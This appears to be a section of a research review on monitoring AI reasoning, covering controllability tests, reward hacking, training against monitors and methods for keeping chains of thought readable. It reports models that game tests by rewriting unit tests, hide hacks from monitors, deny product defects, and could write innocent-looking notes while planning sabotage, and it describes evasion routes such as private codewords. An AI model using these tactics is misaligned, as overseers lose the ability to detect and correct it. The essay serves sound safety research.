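If models reason best in forms they learned in training, an unfamiliar form should make them worse at solving problems even when they are not trying to hide anything. A week-long project tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The researchers told the models to reason only in rhyme, in short words, in a small vocabulary or in numbers, and deleted any text that broke the rule. They scored each model's accuracy on a scale where 0 was its accuracy with no written reasoning and 100 was its accuracy with unrestricted reasoning.

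Nearly every kind of restricted reasoning was better than no reasoning. The exception was reasoning only in numbers about non-mathematical questions, where the models often gave an intermediate number as their final answer. The researchers' best guess is that following a rule while reasoning competes with solving the problem, and does so more the further the rule takes the model from its training text. This is close to the familiarity argument, but they had no measure of that distance. Deleting words from the middle of a chain of thought could also have lowered the models' performance for other reasons.

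It is even less clear that the models were reasoning in the restricted form. Some recent models do better on mathematics when they are given meaningless filler text, and the project found that repeating the question several times also helped. Filler gives the model more token positions at which to calculate in parallel, but it can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because no intermediate result passes through it. To show that a model reasons in an odd form, researchers would therefore have to show that it does better in that form than with the same amount of filler.

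The researchers also tried to get a small model to develop its own notation by rewarding it when it reasoned in emoji and answered correctly. They hoped it might represent five apples with five apple emoji. Instead, it learned to repeat the emoji from the example in its instructions, so rewarding a model for using new symbols evidently does not ensure that it gives them a meaning.

### Obscure codes and invented languages

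Schulz and colleagues' codes had to represent only a handful of values. A code that could express any thought would be much harder to learn, as the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger found in some quick experiments. Roger trained Llama 3 8B and some medium-sized Anthropic models on text in a code that is very rare on the internet, without any translations. After about 160 million tokens, the models still predicted the coded text poorly, and their answers were mostly gibberish once decoded. They did not have this trouble with codes that are common online, and they had less of it when the training included translations.

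Roger distinguishes between a model that starts to reason in an obscure code from some corner of the internet and one that invents a language during its own reinforcement learning. The first would be somewhat worrying, but some people could probably already read the code, so a developer could notice it and learn it. Light training would also probably be enough to get a translation from a strong base model, which had seen the same corner of the internet. In the second case, the only fluent speaker might be the model the developer distrusts.

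Familiarity plays a different role here than in premise 2. The code may be unfamiliar to the monitor and nearly everyone else, but its presence in the training data makes it possible to recover.

Roger thinks invented languages are unlikely to emerge soon, partly because reinforcement learning adds so little information to a model. By his rough estimate, DeepSeek's base model can't be compressed much below 10 gigabytes, while about a megabyte of transcripts would capture what reinforcement learning added to make R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning therefore added about a ten-thousandth as much information, for a broadly similar amount of computing. Another reason is that a model gains nothing by writing in a new code until it can read it, and has no reason to learn to read the code until there is text written in it.

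Critics reply that Roger forced an arbitrary code on the models, whereas reinforcement learning would select for one that came naturally to them. A model might start by switching languages between sentences, then build words from pieces of several languages, and eventually produce text that would take a team of translators hours to untangle. Roger accepted that this made unreadable reasoning slightly more plausible, but still expected it to take a lot of training. Small changes such as dropping words avoid the chicken-and-egg problem because they take almost no extra effort to read. They are also the changes seen most clearly in models' reasoning so far.

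Roger gave a 70% probability that models such as GPT-4o would understand the topics in at least 99% of the reasoning of ordinary Transformers trained in 2025 and 2026, unless someone had deliberately made the reasoning harder to understand. This is a low bar for monitoring, because a monitor that can tell that a passage is about training data may not be able to tell whether the reasoning is a plan to protect the data or to tamper with it.

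### How well models control their reasoning

To disguise its reasoning, a model must be able to control what it writes in its chain of thought, an ability called CoT controllability. Ideally, researchers would measure this by watching a model with bad goals try to evade a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* used a simpler test of whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning. Each of its roughly 13,000 tasks combined a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters.

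The 13 models in the study followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases when it applied to their reasoning, and did much better when it applied to their answers. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but kept breaking it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. Larger open-weight models had more control over their reasoning than smaller ones. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and in one open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

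OpenAI found this reassuring but admitted that it did not know why control was so low. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had much more control. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes these figures from OpenAI's system card and argues that they understate the change, because Astra can do the same work with a shorter chain of thought and shorter chains are easier to control.

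Training may simply have taught models to follow instructions about their reasoning. After METR (2026) fine-tuned open models on reasoning that obeyed one set of instructions, the models became meaningfully better at obeying instructions from a different test. The November study by OpenAI found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Its summary is consistent with the March result, since reinforcement learning on mathematics could weaken control while reinforcement learning on other tasks strengthens it. Training on text from a model that controls its reasoning well could also teach other models to do so, much as fine-tuning taught models to use the word "wait".

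GPT-5.1 had more control than GPT-5. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a post about the March research, notes that GPT-5.1 had learned to adjust how long it reasons and suggests that this skill might go together with control over what it writes. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would fit Astra, which shortens its reasoning a great deal when it knows a monitor is reading it.

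Newer models being more capable does not fully explain the rise. In October, Cheng (2026) reported in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that even weaker Gemini models had more than OpenAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before OpenAI's test existed, so OpenAI's reassuring ceiling of 15.4% did not apply to every leading model even when it was published. Mowshowitz adds that Claude models also used to have far more control than OpenAI's, and suggests that this may be because Anthropic accidentally trained on their reasoning.

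All this fits the idea that models control their reasoning in the ways training has taught them. That idea is less comforting than the original familiarity argument, because it means a change in the training data can remove the habit of writing freely in ordinary prose. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) give further reason for concern in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, where they report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had anticipated.

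Control over wording is still far from steganographic reasoning, because a model can avoid a forbidden word without having to store a result in disguise and use it later. Astra's control also seems to work in only one direction. OpenAI asked it to make its reasoning either easier or harder to monitor while it was hacking. A monitor caught it less often when it was asked to be harder to monitor, but Astra seemed unable to make itself easier to monitor than it already was. Mowshowitz finds this very strange, since a person told to show their work could easily do so.

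### Notes that give nothing away

OpenAI has not seen evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra. It relies mainly on the test with secret mathematics during a software job, in which the monitor caught Astra every time.

Mowshowitz doubts that the test rules out a weaker or less consistent ability. Mathematics is hard to do in one's head beyond a certain point, and the monitor knew what to look for. He guesses that Astra couldn't start reasoning steganographically on its own but could learn to if training offered a gradual path and enough pressure. Schulz and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Their larger model learned to use a hidden code when only its final answers were rewarded, although the puzzle was unusually convenient and supplied the code.

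Mowshowitz also objects that useful notes need not be incriminating. This would hold even if no model ever learned steganography. For example, someone plotting a revolution who knows the secret police will read their notebook can still fill it with train times and the price of eggs.

AI safety research may be especially exposed to this problem. A model helping to train another model has good reason to write detailed notes on how the training could go wrong. It would write much the same notes if it planned to sabotage the training, and a monitor would see nothing unusual in either case.

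Such notes could be legible, necessary for the model to reach its answer and written in entirely familiar language, and even Anwar and colleagues' ideal monitor might learn nothing from them about the model's intentions. OpenAI's secret mathematics test could not detect this problem, because the monitor was looking for the mathematics itself. A better test would give a model the same long calculation in two tasks, one permitted and one forbidden, and check whether a monitor that saw only the reasoning could tell which task was forbidden.

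## Rewarding readable reasoning: what it achieves and what it costs

Where training can push a model's reasoning towards shorthand, silence or bland notes, developers could try to counter this by rewarding chains of thought that are readable or informative, or penalising those that are neither. Many people who rely on monitoring distrust such legibility pressure because the model in the best-known experiment learned to hide its cheating. However, that model was rewarded for looking innocent, which is different from being readable.

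### Readable, innocent or informative

A reward on the reasoning can favour readable wording, innocent-looking content, or text that is informative about what the model does next. Suppose a coding model is about to cheat by making a function always return true, and it might write any of the following first. ("Kel" is the private word for cheating from the earlier example about information.)

| What the model writes before it cheats | Readable | Innocent-looking | Informative |
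|---|---|---|---|
| "The tests only check one function, so I'll make it return true." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I'll look over the function and check the edge cases." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "kel" | No | Yes | Only to a reader who knows the word |

The open admission is the most useful to a monitor, but a penalty for suspicious content discourages it. The remark about edge cases would score well with a grader of wording and a grader of content, yet no monitor could use it. Under a reward for being informative, "kel" might earn as much as the plain sentence, unless something else kept the wording familiar.

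Developers have ordinary reasons to want innocent-looking reasoning. If users can read the chain of thought, for example, it has to comply with the company's usage policies, but a model may recall how to make a dangerous chemical before deciding to refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model write a summary for users, so that developers don't need to train the reasoning itself.

### Training against a monitor

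Baker and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer does train the chain of thought. They had a model less advanced than OpenAI's best at the time repair small codebases until their tests passed. They told it not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. A run counted as cheating if the tests passed, then failed once the researchers undid the model's edits to them. When the reward depended only on the tests, the model cheated more as training went on and described the cheating in its reasoning. This was the set-up in which GPT-4o eventually caught nearly every case. The researchers rewarded another copy of the model only if the tests passed and GPT-4o, reading the chain of thought, raised no flag.

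The copy under pressure wrote more genuine solutions throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating the monitor caught fell to near zero. In a typical case, the model considered a few strategies, mentioned files it wanted to double-check, and then rewrote a unit test to pass trivially.

A developer could instead leave the training alone and use the monitor as a filter, discarding flagged attempts until one passes. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 attempts per problem. Midway through training, the copy without pressure often failed to produce any attempt the monitor accepted. This wastes a lot of computing, but the developer can see that something is wrong. The copy under pressure could always produce an acceptable attempt, but from about a quarter of the way through training, the accepted attempts were increasingly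 likely to be cheats.

Before that point, the pressure had produced more genuine solutions and no extra cheating. A developer might want to stop there, but Baker and colleagues could see when to stop only because they had built tasks in which cheating was easy to count. In ordinary training, a falling number of flags would look like success even if the model were still cheating.

The set-up made cheating easy to hide, though. The monitor saw only the reasoning, so it missed even a crude edit to a test file, and the cheat was simple enough for the model to carry out without writing about it. The tasks also differed from the live training run, in which a similar monitor had caught 95% of the instances of two hacks. Baker and colleagues expected complicated hacks to be harder to hide, because the model might have to reason about them explicitly. They also expected this protection to weaken as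 models improved, and GPT-6 Astra's ability to do hard mathematics without writing out its reasoning suggests that it has.

Google has since reported a milder version of the effect. Cheng quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyses a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning and was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

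At the end of this run, nearly two thirds of the hacks were still not silent, so a monitor would have missed many more than before but still had plenty of evidence. This was a single small run, but it is useful evidence that concealment can develop outside an experiment designed to look for it.

### When a reward on reasoning does harm

These results aren't conclusive, because other experiments have applied pressure to the reasoning and found no concealment. For example, OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after it accidentally graded several models' reasoning.

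In 2026, a group of researchers proposed an account of when such pressure does harm. They divide the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the output, and a text reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward favours whatever computation leads to a good output, while the text reward controls the words. The question is whether any text can earn the text reward and also describe the computation that earns the output reward.

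| Relation between the two rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict: no honest description of the computation earns the text reward | Penalising talk of cheating when cheating is what passes the tests | Falls |
| Orthogonal: an honest description can earn the text reward | Rewarding reasoning written entirely in capitals | None |
| Aligned: text that earns the reward also leads to better outputs | Penalising flawed steps in a derivation | Stays high or rises |

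If a model has to write its reasoning in capitals, that reasoning can still include a plan to hack the tests. But a model can follow a rule against mentioning hacking either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it, and only the first option loses the reward for passing the tests.

The researchers classified several pairs of rewards in advance by whether they conflicted, then trained models on them. One task required models to plant a back door in code, and the other required them to track a series of coin flips. In the coin-flip task, one of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty, which pushed models to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the rest. Models also found the conflicting rewards much harder to learn, perhaps because they start with a strong tendency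 to write what they are computing. Some earlier experiments may have found no concealment because training stopped before the pressure overcame that tendency.

Process supervision means grading the steps of a model's work as well as its result. Whether grading the steps helps depends on what the grader is looking for and what else earns reward. Many researchers had considered process supervision safer than grading results alone, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. But Baker and colleagues point out that penalising suspicious thoughts is also a form of process supervision, and it made their model harder to understand.

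This also makes the account hard to use in practice. A penalty for mentioning cheating is harmful only when cheating would increase the model's reward, so a developer who doesn't know that a task has a loophole will wrongly classify the penalty as harmless. The account also assumes that the model does its important reasoning in the text. If the model has already settled on an answer without writing out its reasoning, a reward for sound steps may only teach it to write a more convincing derivation.

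Pressure can also arise without any text reward. Training that scores only the output can affect the reasoning too, and Baker and colleagues worry about a subtler effect of their own practice. OpenAI used its monitor's flags to find and repair loopholes in its training tasks. Loopholes the monitor missed stayed open, so training could keep reinforcing hacks that models didn't mention. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this.

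### Paying for plain wording

A reward for readable wording should be orthogonal in most cases, since a model can usually say in plain English what it would have said in jumbled text. The best-known example is the language-consistency reward that DeepSeek used to train R1 after R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. This reward is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, and DeepSeek added it to the accuracy reward.

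The reward kept the reasoning in one language. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it, the reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. Mixing languages may have helped a little with code, or the extra reward may just have diverted some of the training. The reward improved only the wording, so a model that planned to cheat in flawless English would still have received it in full.

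In an earlier experiment, in 2024, OpenAI researchers tried to make a model's solutions easier to check. They set up a game between a prover, which wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier, which judged whether they were right. The researchers trained the prover to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in a "helpful" role and for wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. Then they retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and ran another round.

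Over the rounds of training, the helpful solutions became more accurate, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time to check the work became better at judging the helpful solutions. When a model was trained for correctness alone, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its heavily optimised solutions as its less optimised ones. But that model got more problems right, and the researchers called the difference a legibility tax.

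The prover-verifier game differs from Baker and colleagues' experiment in ways that probably matter. In the game, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when a convincing solution was wrong, and they kept retraining the verifier on the latest misleading solutions. GPT-4o, the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment, was not retrained this way, and the other model's reward did not depend on whether GPT-4o's verdicts were true.

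The prover-verifier game also trained solutions meant for a reader. Reasoning models, which appeared soon afterwards, separate the reasoning from the answer, so a developer can train only the answer to be clear. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed prover-verifier training among several ideas for making the reasoning itself more legible. To use it against reward hacking, a developer would need reliable labels for which runs were hacks, but the monitor is usually supposed to provide those labels.

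### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues recommended not putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. They accepted that this might mean releasing slightly less capable models or paying more to run them, which they called a monitorability tax. In their experiment, the tax included the genuine solutions that only the model whose chain of thought was under pressure had produced.

The size of the tax depends on what a developer has to give up. Guan, Wang and colleagues describe a way to keep it fairly small in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on OpenAI's December 2025 study. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and a smaller model can often make up for its size by reasoning for longer. A developer can therefore run a smaller model at high reasoning effort instead of a large one at low effort. The smaller model can perform as well as the large one or only slightly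 worse, and its reasoning is much easier to monitor, but this approach uses more compute overall.

Some invented numbers show how the costs fall. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it writes. Suppose the large model has 400 billion weights and answers after 1,000 tokens, while the small one has 100 billion weights and needs 6,000 tokens:

| | Large model, low effort | Small model, high effort |
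|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 800 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| Writing speed | 75 tokens per second | 150 tokens per second |
| Time to answer | 13 seconds | 40 seconds |

The tax is 50% more computing and 200% more waiting time. A customer who pays by the token would notice both if the price reflected the computing. Under a flat subscription, the company would pay for the extra computing and the customer would only have to wait longer. The wait may not matter for an agent that works overnight, but in a conversation it could be a bigger problem than the extra computing.

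The swap can replace a large model at low effort, but it also has a limit: when a task needs the largest model at its highest effort, no smaller model can catch up by writing more. The developer would then have to accept less capability in exchange for readable reasoning, and leave some problems unsolved. This matters because the most capable models at full effort could also do the most damage. However, they write a lot at that setting, which helps the monitor.

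Guan and colleagues describe other ways to improve monitorability, which use more compute but leave the model unchanged. A developer can give a weak monitor more time to reason, which helps more when the monitor can see the chain of thought. The developer can also ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and show the monitor the reasoning behind its replies. In preliminary tests, follow-up questions improved monitorability substantially in many of the environments. A developer could save money by questioning the model only about runs that looked suspicious or had high stakes. However, a model that was hiding something could also mislead the questioner.

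### Rewarding the reasoning for predicting the output

A developer could also try to train for monitorability directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows, measured by mutual information. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It also uses no examples labelled as good or bad behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance what misbehaviour to look for.

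As in GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and each attempt consists of some reasoning and an output. The training program then takes one output at a time and asks how probable the model would have found it after each of the chains of thought in the group:

reward = ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning ÷ average probability after all the group's reasoning) ÷ length of the output

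Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.275), or about 1.07. If the reasoning in every attempt were so bland that it could have preceded any of the outputs, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be 0. Real outputs are much longer and have tiny probabilities, but the reward depends only on the ratio of the first probability to the average.

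The program caps the reward at the 75th percentile of attempts. Otherwise, a model could raise its average reward by making its clearest reasoning even clearer, which would barely help a monitor. With the cap, the top quarter of attempts all get the same reward, so the model improves mainly by making its less informative reasoning clearer.

So far, nothing prevents the model from adopting "kel" as a code for cheating, which would be highly informative by this measure. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far the model may change what it does after a given piece of reasoning:

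divergence = Σ (new probability² ÷ old probability) − 1

The sum covers the possible outputs for a given prompt and chain of thought. Suppose "kel" meant nothing to the original model, which cheated half the time after writing it. If the trained model cheated 90% of the time after the same word, the divergence would be 0.9² ÷ 0.5 + 0.1² ÷ 0.5 − 1, or 0.64. Whenever the divergence exceeds a set budget, the program gives the penalty more weight. The experiments used budgets between 0.4 and 1, so the penalty would discourage a private code but not rule it out. Training applies the reward only to how the model writes its reasoning and the penalty only to how it turns that reasoning into an output.

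The penalty ties words to the meanings they had when training began. If a model still reasons in ordinary English at that point, the penalty preserves language that monitors can already read. In a model like o3, which had already given "watchers" and "Redwood" new uses, it would preserve those uses instead. The method may therefore work best before a model's language has drifted.

A model can earn the reward in two ways, and the formula favours neither. The model can go on cheating but reveal it in its reasoning, or it can shift towards reasoning that leads to honest work.

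### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS 120B after training with a length penalty. They scored its reasoning by combining Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scores for legibility and coverage, and its average on graduate-level science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the token savings from the length penalty. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings. A simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive with the method here, so length may account for much of the benefit.

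The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour. A small Qwen model, trained against a monitor much as Baker and colleagues' model had been, wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The third model, another version of GPT-OSS 120B, played a customer-support agent and denied that products had defects. It had learned to do this from invented documents, some of which described a monitor and the threat of being shut down if its reasoning revealed what it was doing.

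| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor catches the misbehaviour | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Misbehaves and escapes the monitor | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row combines the two above it. The figures for the support model cover only cases in which the product had a defect. Both models misbehaved less often after the training, and the monitor caught more of the misbehaviour that remained. The share of problems the coding model solved properly also rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The researchers swapped chains of thought between the old and new versions and found that this improvement came mainly from the reasoning. The old version could already turn such reasoning into correct code, and the training led the model to write it.

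Longer text explains little of this. When the researchers rewarded a copy of the coding model for length until it wrote about as much, the monitor caught only 3.9% of its hacks. The support model's reasoning did not get longer.

Without the limit on divergence, the monitor caught more of the coding model's hacks (54.5%), but it wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs instead of 3.9%, and the model solved only 20.7% of the problems properly. The support model did better without the limit, because it stopped denying defects altogether. The right limit therefore probably depends on the task, and a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

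### Gains and losses on ordinary models

Repairing a deliberately damaged model may be easier than improving an ordinary one, so Anwar and colleagues also trained an undamaged 7B DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests. A monitor read the request and part of the reasoning, then predicted whether the answer would be safe. They scored the monitor by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe answers, for which guessing gives 50%. With Qwen3.5 as the monitor, balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on the first set, from 68.1% to 73.4% on the second and from 64.5% to 69.8% on the third. The reasoning became slightly shorter on all three.

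The training seems to have reduced false starts, in which the model wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer, misleading the monitor. But cutting the reasoning short didn't change the outcome any more than it had before the training, so the reasoning predicted the answer better without clearly having more influence on it.

The evidence that the training makes written steps more load-bearing is weaker. When GPT-OSS 20B judged real-life disputes with a hint in the prompt, the share of its responses with a load-bearing passage rose from 24% before training to 32% after. The margins of error overlap, and the responses more than doubled in length, so these passages made up a smaller share of the text.

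Any loss in task performance appears to be small. For the compressed model, Anwar and colleagues report equal or better results on competition mathematics and a broad set of exam questions. The clearest drawback is increased token use, though this varies a great deal. The compressed model lost about a fifth of its token savings on science questions, the model judging disputes doubled its output, and the model facing harmful requests wrote less. Training also takes more computation, because the program has to score every output against every chain of thought in its group. A group of eight attempts needs 64 such scores, and the added computation would be harder to manage for agents that take hundreds of steps.

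A model could earn the reward without revealing anything about cheating, for example by announcing that it will add comments to its code. Because the reward compares attempts with one another, it also gives a model no reason to mention what the model does every time. If all four attempts at a problem ended in exactly the same hack, every chain of thought would predict that hack equally well. Mentioning the hack would then earn nothing, even though it would help a monitor that had never seen the model before.

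The training doesn't remove a model's ability to conceal things either. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful change in how well the compressed model could control its reasoning, after adjusting for length. They cite Gemini 4 Argon as a model that generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when told to. They also leave open whether the gains would last through further training or hold for a model that was actively trying to evade its monitor. Their largest model is far less capable than Gemini 4 Argon.

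### Who would pay?

Every drawback measured so far is modest, which is a reason for optimism. DeepSeek lost a little accuracy in programming, and Anwar and colleagues gave up some of the tokens that compression had saved. Guan and colleagues' swap mostly requires more computing. Developers can also adjust how much of these drawbacks they accept. Many models already have a setting for reasoning effort, so a company could require long, visible reasoning for work on its security systems and allow short answers to questions about recipes.

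Competition discourages companies from keeping reasoning readable. Customers notice a slow or expensive answer immediately, but they can't see how easy a model is to monitor. A company that accepts longer reasoning bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed by unnoticed misbehavior. A rival can also lose monitorability without deciding to. Better pretraining makes models more capable of reasoning silently, and recurrent depth may add to this, so shorter reasoning can be a by-product of a better model.

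GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning may be an example. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider decline in monitorability, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. Neither shows that competition is the cause. But a developer that wanted to reverse the trend would have to give up some capability or find a training method that works at this scale.

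The modest tradeoffs were also measured in models that still had to write out much of their reasoning. As models learn to do more silently, a developer that wants long written reasoning will have to use smaller or older models, and the gap in capability between those and the best models will add to what the developer gives up. Anwar and colleagues' method might avoid this problem, because it rewards a model for writing down what it is about to do even if it doesn't need to. That makes it the most promising of these approaches for short, simple misbehaviour, but nobody has reported trying it on a leading model.

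A company can lose the monitorability of its models' reasoning even if it is willing to make sacrifices to keep it. Anthropic meant to hide the reasoning from its graders but accidentally exposed it more than once. Redwood Research argues that training against the chain of thought substantially reduces its monitorability, and that oversight is roughly as strong as its weakest point. If so, preserving monitorability also requires careful engineering, which a company under pressure to release its next model may be tempted to skimp on.

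Companies have the strongest reason to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning when they run the models themselves. They suffer the damage if an agent sabotages their code, and no customer is waiting for the answer. For models sold to others, a common standard that every developer must meet could spread the burden. The standard would have to measure how well a monitor detects independently confirmed misbehaviour. If it only counted flags, developers could comply most easily by training the model against the monitor.
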